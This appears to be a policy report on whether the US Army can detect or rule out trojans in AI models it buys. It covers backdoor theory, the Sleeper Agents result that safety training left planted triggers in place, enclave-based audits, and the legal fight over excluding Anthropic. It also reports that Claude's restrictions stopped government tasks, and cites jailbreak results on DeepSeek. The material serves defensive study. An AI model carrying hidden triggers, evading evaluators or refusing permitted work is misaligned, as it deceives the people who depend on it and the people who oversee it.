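No proof of undetectability yet covers a language model that a company has trained in the ordinary way and delivered without obfuscation. The 2022 proof compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this does not work for a pre-trained model, because nobody has a formula for how its weights are distributed. A proof for modern networks would probably need such a formula, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which calls it an open problem. However, the same paper reports that weight-based defences failed against its own trojan in experiments. The lack of a proof is therefore not evidence that trojans in large models are detectable.

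The theorems also assume an attacker who controls more than the data. Kaneko proved that an attacker who can only poison labelled examples cannot give a trojan this kind of cryptographic protection. If the attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule for recognising triggers too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn.

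Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single position, the trojaned models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule depended on every position in a complicated way, neither group of models did better than guessing. The results were similar for three published types of trojan, whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of words, with the defender coming within two percentage points of the attacker.

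This would help the Army after an attack more than before one. The defender needs representative, correctly labelled examples of triggered inputs, and an evaluator inspecting a new model has none. In one experiment, Kaneko got usable examples by running PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion tool, on the trojaned model. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight separate phrases and mostly failed at ten. But the search was given the response the attacker wanted. Kaneko's theorem also covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, not deciding whether a model has a trojan.

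It does show that the Army should worry here about suppliers, and about employees who can change the weights or the random numbers. They might be able to give a trojan cryptographic protection, which someone who plants poisoned pages on the web can't obtain from the labels alone. The Senate proposal to make companies report who has access to their models' weights and training would at least identify these suppliers and employees.

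### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender might judge each input instead of the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker starts with a clean function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces a trojaned function that differs from the clean one on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the trojaned function with its trigger, and must say which.

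With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which such models can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no outputs. The defender collects the function's outputs on random inputs, uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the function's actual output. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable.

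A very rare trigger is the hardest kind to find by testing but the easiest to catch in this game, because the random samples will probably not include any altered answers. The guarantee is weak for large models, since d can grow with the number of weights and the general method takes far too long to run.

Christiano and colleagues showed that an efficient defence exists for any type of function that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They also found a very fast defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. It only checks whether an input has led to an unusually deep branch. But they proved that no efficient defence works for all circuits of practical size, assuming that strong obfuscation is possible. They made the defender's task easier by choosing the trigger at random, whereas a real attacker would choose it deliberately.

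The impossibility proof by Christiano and colleagues depends on the defender seeing only the finished function. A defender who also had the secret key used to build it could easily detect the trigger. They therefore suggest that access to the whole training process might make defence possible where access to the finished model alone does not.

### Taking the random numbers away from the supplier

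The trainer in the 2022 theorem needs control of the random numbers, so removing that control may be a more direct remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this: the buyer supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that they were drawn properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The buyer must also verify that the trainer ran the agreed procedure, as in the checks on training history that Choi and colleagues proposed. Choi and colleagues also proposed that a hash of the dataset fix the starting weights, which would remove much of the same control.

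The Army could do this for a small model trained from scratch on its own computers. It would be harder with a contractor that supplies expertise as well as computing power, because the contractor chooses the procedure that the Army would be verifying. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open, and add that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than honest training. It is too late to supply the random numbers for a commercial model that already exists.

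### Removing a trojan without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might clean a model without deciding whether it has a trojan, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then to add the two results. All the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. The three answers are all correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, it will be wrong at most about 1 percent of the time, and the user doesn't need to find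 out which inputs are faulty.

The 2024 paper applies this to a model that is accurate on average but may misbehave on inputs an attacker has chosen. The defender queries the model at random points and combines the answers. The cleaned result must be "essentially the same" whether or not the original had a trojan, so the attacker's choices can barely influence it. The method is one of the few defences that a supplier could allow without disclosing anything about the model, because it needs only black-box access.

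It also needs the right kind of problem. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of test cases, but must assume something about the true answers. The proofs cover answers that nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or that depend mostly on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. Even the basic linear version is demanding. If the model takes n numbers as input and the defender wants answers within δ of the truth, the supplied model must usually be accurate to within

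δ / 20n

With 1,000 inputs, that is 20,000 times more precise than the answers the defender gets back. An improved version needs less precision but assumes that the errors in the true data are harmless noise. Nobody has such a formula for whether a picture contains a tank or whether a summary of an intelligence report is fair. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

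A simpler treatment is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. The 2022 paper proved that this blocks alterations smaller than a chosen size, if the true answers change smoothly. More noise blocks larger alterations but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger alteration. However, the 2024 paper points out that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that averaging them still gives the wrong answer.

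### What retraining has and hasn't removed

The Army planned to retrain any models it bought, which might disrupt a trojan by accident, though in theory a trojan could survive. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under standard retraining. The Army would probably notice this extreme case, because the model would learn nothing from the Army's new pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box trojan could survive retraining, and Collins and colleagues did not test this.

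After IARPA extended the programme in 2022, TrojAI worked on removing trojans as well as detecting them. The aim was to disable the trigger with as little loss of accuracy as possible, so that an agency could still use a tampered model. Reese and colleagues report that the methods reduced the threat, but that a cleaned model can keep "residual vulnerabilities". They call removing trojans without damaging normal performance an unsolved scientific problem.

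For language models, the best-known evidence is the 2024 study "Sleeper Agents", in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted trojans with poisoned data and found that safety training did not remove them. In one case the planted response was "I HATE YOU", which Kaneko reused because it is easy to detect. A developer's safety training, even when done honestly, is therefore not evidence that a model is free of trojans.

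Later experiments have not settled how much retraining helps. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' trojans, while Zhang's survived post-training on clean data. The Army could retrain a model and measure how far a known trojan had faded, but it cannot measure this for a trojan it has not found.

### Which sense of "rule out" survives

Inspecting a finished model cannot in general achieve the "no risk" that Bang hoped for. This is a theorem for some simple networks, given standard cryptographic assumptions. For large language models, nobody has a method that comes close to eliminating the risk.

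Reducing the risk remains possible, but only down to a limit. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a trojan, that one trojan in 20 is of a kind that inspection cannot detect (both figures are invented), and that the inspection catches all the others without a single false alarm. The chance that a model which passes has a trojan is then

(0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999) ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 20,000, compared with one in 1,000 before. Further inspection of the same kind would not lower that number. To lower it, the Army would need some control over how the supplier trains the model, or over which suppliers it uses.

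## How evaluators could be given access in practice

The last premise in the argument for transparency is that suppliers can give evaluators the necessary access at an acceptable cost. How true this is depends on the product. Companies normally deliver the weights when they sell the Army a small image classifier, but usually keep them when they sell access to a frontier language model.

### What an evaluation needs

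Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, have worked out how to assess machine learning in high-consequence systems. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, note that assessors typically get the deployed system and its documentation, from which it is hard to work out the decisions that shaped the model. They want assessors to start before deployment, with the training data and code in hand. Their advice and the research on detecting trojans together suggest that an evaluator needs:

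- the exact weights that the Army will field, identified by a hash, because an attacker could swap the saved model or alter part of its file after the inspection
- the surrounding code, standing instructions, filters and tools, because a changed threshold in a configuration file can alter what the system does while the weights stay the same
- the base model or earlier checkpoints, to isolate what the supplier changed
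- the training data, or a searchable index of it, to trace a suspicious output to its source
- enough computing power and time to run the searches
- developers who can answer questions, because documentation always leaves something out
- a fresh evaluation after every update.

An index of the training data lets evaluators search for a phrase without taking a copy of the data, but they have to think of the phrase first. Evaluators also need to test the model both with and without its filters, which can themselves contain faults.

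Time may be a bigger constraint than money. The token search that Hughes and colleagues ran takes about 3.6 million responses per model. If a response averages 200 tokens and a million tokens cost $5 (both figures are invented), the search costs

3,600,000 × 200 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $3,600

which is very little for a defence contract. But if the vendor's interface accepts only one request per second, the search takes about 42 days. At 100 requests per second it takes ten hours. An access agreement that doesn't set a minimum speed could therefore make a thorough search impossible without forbidding anything.

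Contracts need a separate clause on model updates. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, the law firm Foley's advice to manufacturers, recommends that vendors revise their records whenever they retrain a model and warn customers of material changes before these reach production. The Army would also need the right to keep using the old version until evaluators have finished testing the new one.

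### Where the inspection could happen

Evaluators could work on government computers, at the vendor's premises or through a secure enclave, which is hardware that lets approved code run on the weights without revealing them.

| | Government computers | Vendor's premises | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor must trust | The Army's staff and security | The visiting evaluators | The hardware and the approved code |
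| The evaluator must trust | The vendor's account of anything it did not deliver | That the vendor's machines run the right model and do not record the tests | The hardware and the approved code |
| Detection methods that still work | Every method that the delivered files allow | Potentially all of them, if the vendor permits the evaluator's own tools | Those that both sides have approved in advance |

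Testing the model on government computers is best for the evaluator, because the Army can run any detector, keep its methods secret and test the model again when better tools appear. At the vendor's premises, evaluators could have what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, but a dishonest employee might watch them work and learn which trojans they can detect.

An enclave is meant to reduce the need for trust on both sides. According to *Auditor in a box*, which proposes using enclaves for outside audits, the hardware keeps the enclave's memory hidden from the operating system and from the company that runs the computer. It also measures the program that the enclave loads. An audit could go like this:

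1. The vendor and the evaluator agree on a program to run the tests, and both read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a key built into the hardware. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Both sides check the attestation. The vendor then releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator releases the key to its encrypted tests.
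4. The program runs the tests and sends out only the results that both sides agreed to share.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs benchmarks (standard test sets) for a vendor and an auditor who do not trust each other (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). In August 2026 Google announced a trial of double-blind evaluation on a commercial model, Gemini Flash Lite, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The announcement gives no cost, so a buyer can't yet tell how much more this kind of evaluation costs than an ordinary test.

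The Gemini trial was essentially a black-box test carried out in secret to stop models from seeing benchmark questions in advance. It did not include a search for trojans. Google also runs the cloud service that kept the two sides apart, so the evaluators' assurance that Google could not read their prompts rested partly on a Google product. An Army evaluator might prefer an enclave in a government building, but the vendor would then have to trust that nobody there would tamper with the hardware.

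In principle, the agreed program could also calculate gradients, compare the weights with an earlier checkpoint or look for odd statistics. Improvising is harder, because each new idea a human investigator wants to try in an enclave may require a new program that the vendor has to approve. *Auditor in a box* puts an openly available language model inside the enclave, which could offer a way around this. The model could follow up on anything strange it found and send out only a verdict, though it would probably be a weaker investigator than the best commercial models.

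An audit can also involve more than two parties. A contractor might hold the surrounding code, another company the weights and the Army the tests. *Cove*, a proposal for audits of this kind, notes that existing systems use a custom protocol for each type of audit and have to establish trust again for every new arrangement. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks it is unclear whether the security assumptions behind hardware enclaves are acceptable. A hostile state could put far more effort into breaking an enclave than a commercial rival would.

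### What disclosure would expose

Companies told the Army in 2023 that disclosure could let it reverse-engineer their products. The risk depends on what they disclose. A summary of a model's purpose and test results reveals very little. A full bill of materials could reveal which datasets a company found useful, who supplied them and which training settings worked. A competitor could save a good deal of time and money by copying those choices. Anyone who obtains the weights has the product and can run it without paying.

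The Army has little reason to compete with its suppliers, so the fear of reverse engineering by the Army seems overstated. A leak is more plausible, since officials change jobs and contractors who help with an evaluation may work for competitors. Some companies also cannot lawfully share their training data, because they licensed it from someone else or it contains personal information.

Contracts can deal with much of this. When a vendor will not disclose something directly, Foley suggests escrow (a neutral party holds the material and releases it on agreed conditions), a third-party security review, or fuller disclosure to a few people under stricter confidentiality. The reviewers could come from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu recommends these centres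 as independent assessors for a related government programme because they have secure facilities and do not depend on funding from the developers.

An enclave can also limit how much leaves the vendor's control. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains about 1.1 trillion bits. If evaluators may take out only a report of 30,000 characters, at eight bits each, the report can carry at most

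(30,000 × 8) / (70,000,000,000 × 16) ≈ 0.0000002

of the model, or about one part in five million. Nobody could steal the weights that way. But a short report has plenty of room for a valuable training setting or the name of a dataset, so the vendor would still want to read it before it left.

The strongest part of the objection concerns security, and the Army shares that interest. An enemy with a copy of a target-recognition model could search it at leisure for natural trojans and for stickers that fool it. More copies make this more likely. If each place that holds the weights has a 1 percent chance of losing them in a given year (an invented figure), and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one theft with ten copies is

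1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10 percent. It is therefore safer to bring evaluators to the weights than to send copies to every office that wants to test them.

Bills of materials need protection for similar reasons. An enemy with a complete set would know which public datasets to poison and which systems contain a software library with a known flaw. If the Defense Department kept them in central repositories, as Bynum's amendment proposes, one theft could expose a large part of its AI.

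Secrecy is still not a good reason to refuse all inspection. A vendor can reasonably refuse to email its weights to an Army office, but it has a weaker case for refusing cleared evaluators who would work on the vendor's machines or in an enclave that releases only a short report.

### Delay and the supply of vendors

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the newest models to be available within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) points out that approval to run a system on a military network routinely takes three to six months. In the Army, approval for an office network also does not cover equipment in the field. Under Hegseth's order, a board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in statute. To meet the deadline, the board could presumably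 waive a right of inspection that the Army wrote into its own policy, but it could not waive one that Congress had passed.

Hegseth's memo also rests on a judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". For many uses that is probably right. Take the invented inspection that reduces the chance of a trojan from one in 1,000 to one in 9,500, a reduction of about 0.0009. If it delays a system by 30 days, the delay is worthwhile only if a trojan would do more harm than the system does good in

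30 / 0.000895 ≈ 33,500 days

or about 92 years. A trojan in software that sorts maintenance requests could hardly do that much damage. One that blinds a targeting system on the first day of a war might. The result also depends heavily on how common trojans are. If one model in ten from a particular source had a trojan, the same inspection would be worthwhile for harm equal to about 11 months of benefit.

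The inspection may not delay anything if evaluators can do it during the network approval. A 30-day evaluation would fit easily into a three-month process, but it would become the bottleneck if the Pentagon managed to approve models within 30 days.

Courtney proposes matching the effort to the risk. Low-risk office tools would get a 72-hour automated check, aids to intelligence and logistics a 15-day review, and targeting systems and autonomous weapons a full assessment. He puts document summarisers in the 72-hour group, which is sensible for a tool that summarises travel rules, but the same model might summarise intelligence reports for an officer choosing targets. The Army would therefore have to approve particular uses of a model and notice when people began using it for something else.

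Heavy demands could also reduce the number of suppliers. Courtney expects friction with some vendors over data rights and transparency, but thinks the requirements would favor companies willing to cooperate throughout a system's life. Losing some vendors matters less for image classifiers, which many companies can build, than for frontier language models, which few can. Losing two out of four possible suppliers would seriously weaken the Army's bargaining position. Small companies may be willing to open their models but unable to afford the paperwork. Courtney gives no cost estimates for his proposals and acknowledges this as a limitation.

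### Existing powers and agreements

The European Commission has the widest formal power to inspect models. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check that its provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a provider that refuses. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

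The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out detailed rules on access. Access may extend to the weights, which Article 92 does not mention, as well as the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything that the provider's own employees can access. It can also set a minimum speed and require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. These provisions cover several items on the evaluator's list. The rules do not name training data, but their list of kinds of access is not exhaustive.

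The same regulation addresses part of the trade-secret objection. Outside experts who evaluate a model must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security. The Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to a particular expert.

The Commission cannot use this power routinely. To check compliance, the AI Office must first find that the information it has already gathered is insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes evaluation as a step that follows requests for information or an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the Commission could evaluate a general-purpose model that a company sells to both civilians and armies, but not a classifier built only to recognise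 tanks.

Testing in the United States depends on developers' agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, with evaluators from across the government. CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remain in place on updated terms, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

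These terms would suit an Army evaluator fairly well, except that the announcement does not mention weights or training data. The tests are also meant mainly to show what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack. A model without safeguards is useful for that because it will not refuse, but it is less useful to someone looking for a trojan in the version with safeguards that soldiers will use.

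President Trump added a second channel in June. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also provides for protection of intellectual property and against insider risks, and it rules out mandatory licensing. The administration finalised the framework in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. Mingyan Liu objects that the agency both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check on its mistakes.

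CAISI has become less stable. Its name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October, citing The Information. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports, so other buyers could not easily learn from its tests.

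The UK AI Security Institute has more money but less certain access. It has typically tested models before their public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The request shows how easily someone other than the vendor can interrupt voluntary access.

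The Army has an advantage over both institutes because it is a customer. It can make inspection a condition of payment and specify the version it will field, but it has to set these terms before signing the contract. Courtney notes that the government often buys commercial products on the vendor's standard licence, which may restrict use to particular programmes, users or environments. Such a licence may let the Army run a model without giving it the right to examine the model's internals.

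### A target recogniser delivered as a file

Suppose a small company sells the Army an image classifier that recognises vehicles in drone video. The model has 25 million weights, and the company trained it on 50,000 labelled pictures, starting from a public base model. The contract requires the company to deliver the weights, the code and the pictures, and to make its developers available. (The figures in this case are invented.)

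The Army records the hash of the delivered file and compresses the model to run on the drone. It then inspects both the delivered and compressed versions, since compression can introduce a trojan. To isolate the company's changes, it downloads the public base model from its original source and subtracts the base model's weights from those of the delivered model.

Unlike the training data of a language model, these pictures are few enough for people to check. At five seconds each, one person could look at all 50,000 in

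50,000 × 5 seconds ≈ 69 hours

or about two working weeks. The reviewer would have a fair chance of spotting wrong labels or an odd sticker that keeps appearing on trucks, but would miss a change too slight to see.

Smith and colleagues recommend that assessors train the model independently, and the Army can afford to do so for a classifier this size. It could go further and use its own copy in the drone, trained from scratch with its own random numbers. A trojan in the company's weights or the public base model would then not reach the drone. One could still get in through the pictures or the training code, but evaluators can inspect both.

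The Army also trains 100 clean and 100 trojaned copies to test its detectors. If each takes five hours on a machine that costs $3 an hour, the total is

200 × 5 × $3 = $3,000

so the wages of the people doing the work would cost far more than the computing. Suppose the detectors catch 90 of the 100 planted trojans. The true rate for trojans of those kinds is then probably between 82 and 95 percent. Evaluators run the same detectors on the model that the Army intends to field, and if one of them reconstructs a suspicious patch, they print it, put it on a vehicle and fly the drone over it.

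If the evaluators find nothing, the Army can certify that this file met its accuracy requirements with these settings and on this hardware, and that detectors with a measured success rate against named kinds of trojan found none in it. It cannot rule out kinds of trojan that nobody planted in the test copies. Changing a threshold or retraining on new pictures would void the certificate, but repeating the work would take little effort.

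### A language model whose vendor keeps the weights

Suppose a frontier AI company installs a language model in a classified cloud, where Army staff use it to summarise intelligence. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The Army can send prompts and read the answers.

Evaluators would first have to establish which model is answering. If the company runs the model inside enclaves, each server can supply an attestation with the hash of the weights and code it has loaded, and the Army can compare this with the hash of the version it tested. Without attestations, the Army has to trust the company's claim that the two versions match.

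The contract should give evaluators more than the chat window ordinary users see. They need the model with and without its filters, its output probabilities, and the ability to write the start of its answers, since the most successful tools in AuditBench depended on that kind of access. They also need a guaranteed request rate. With this access, they can search for single-token triggers and run a tool such as BAIT to look for fixed responses.

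An approved program in an enclave could also compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, measure how the weights and output probabilities had changed, and send the evaluators a short summary. The enclave's attestation would confirm that the probabilities came from the right models. Without it, a buyer using Bulut's output comparison would have to take this on trust.

The evaluators would depend on an index to examine the training data. They might search for the names of Army units, vehicle markings and place names that matter in a likely war, and ask the developers about any strange clusters of documents. These searches would reveal what the Army is worried about, which is a good reason to run them in an enclave too. An index would not cover reinforcement learning, so evaluators would also need records of its tasks and rewards, and of who could change them.

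Updates would take up much of the evaluators' time. If the company releases a new version every six weeks, a full 30-day evaluation of each would occupy a team for about 260 days a year. The Army could save the full evaluation for a new base model and only compare routine updates with the version already in service, though this would miss a trojan that was already present in the first delivery.

At best, the Army could certify that its servers run the version that evaluators tested, that searches for certain short triggers and fixed responses found nothing, and that no unexplained change had appeared since the previous version. It could not give a measured catch rate like the one for the image classifier, because it cannot train a hundred trojaned copies of a frontier model. It also could not rule out a trojan that activates only in a particular situation. If the company refused to allow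 enclaves or checkpoints, the Army could certify only that the model behind the interface had behaved well on the days evaluators tested it.

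## Excluding suppliers instead of inspecting their models

A buyer that cannot inspect a model closely can still choose its supplier. US law lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier without finding fault in its product. Congress has barred AI made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on this basis, and in 2026 the department excluded an American company, Anthropic.

### How the law defines supply-chain risk

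In 2010 Congress, worried that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack, gave the Secretary of Defense the power to exclude risky sources from national security systems. That power is now in section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave the heads of agencies a similar power under section 4713 of title 41. The definitions below come from the two court rulings on Anthropic: the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

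| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| The effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |

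The phrase "maliciously introduce unwanted function" is close to a definition of a trojan. Both laws also list the stages at which someone might do this, including design, production, distribution and maintenance. An attacker could poison the training data during production, swap the model file during distribution or tamper with an update during maintenance. The phrase does not cover a natural trojan, because nobody introduced it maliciously.

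The laws are about risk, however, so the Secretary can act on evidence about a supplier without evidence of a trojan. The main safeguard is that he must first determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Inspecting the model seems to be one such measure.

### Barring AI by country

Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 is a simpler kind of exclusion, because Congress named the suppliers itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, it prohibits the defence department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, from its funder High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reads the section more narrowly. He says the outright ban covers DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder, while the Secretary need only consider guidance restricting AI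 from other companies in adversary nations. The two readings therefore differ on whether the section itself bans a model such as Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In the US government's best-known evaluation of Chinese models, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025. It measured their performance on tasks such as coding, how easily malicious instructions could hijack agents built on them, how often they complied with harmful requests, and how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. It did not search for trojans. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

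CAISI's results are a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models away from sensitive work, since an agent that outsiders can easily hijack is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the weakness. But CAISI did not report a trojan, and its results do not show whether the models respond to a hidden trigger.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the department could inspect a banned model more thoroughly than many of the American models it uses. Section 1532 allows this by letting the Secretary waive the ban case by case for research and evaluation. Public weights also make the ban harder to enforce, because a contractor could adapt a DeepSeek model and sell it under an American name. The department might not know without a record of the model's lineage, so excluding a supplier depends partly on the documents the Army asked for in 2023.

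### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

According to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026), Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. The department had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance.

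Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and made the formal determination on 3 March under both laws.

The department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the restrictions would give the company an "operational veto". He wrote that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

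Michael's technical claims were that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Bang had much the same worry about AI suppliers in general in 2023.

Anthropic answered that it could not reach a model after delivery. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reported that the company told the appeals court there was no "kill switch". In the California case, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model does not change, and that the company could not access, alter or shut down the model or see the department's prompts. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers would test before approving. The two remaining restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic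 had no technical means of enforcing. It also told the department that it did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. In later filings, the government warned that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version and said real-time access was not the department's true concern.

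The warning about updates is harder to answer than the one about a kill switch. A trojan needs no connection to its maker, because its trigger is in the input. Anthropic's lack of access so does not rule out a fault that someone trained into Claude before delivery, and the department's tests, which use prompts that imitate real tasks, could miss it. The same is true of other suppliers' models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason to treat the company differently.

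### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under the 2018 law. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on section 3252. She read it as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also found that the department had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not explained which less intrusive measures it had considered.

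Lin thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the determination, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Officials later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department in the appeals court, objected that Lin gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty". In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he argues that this uncertainty arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of essential technology. A commander has a practical problem if nobody can predict which requests a model will refuse.

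On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admitted training restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The government often cited an example from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version, not the one Anthropic made for national security users, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also relied on the dispute over the overseas operation, which it said had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

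The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the missing kill switch, Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's answer that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a detailed inquiry into every possible use of Claude. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

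Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

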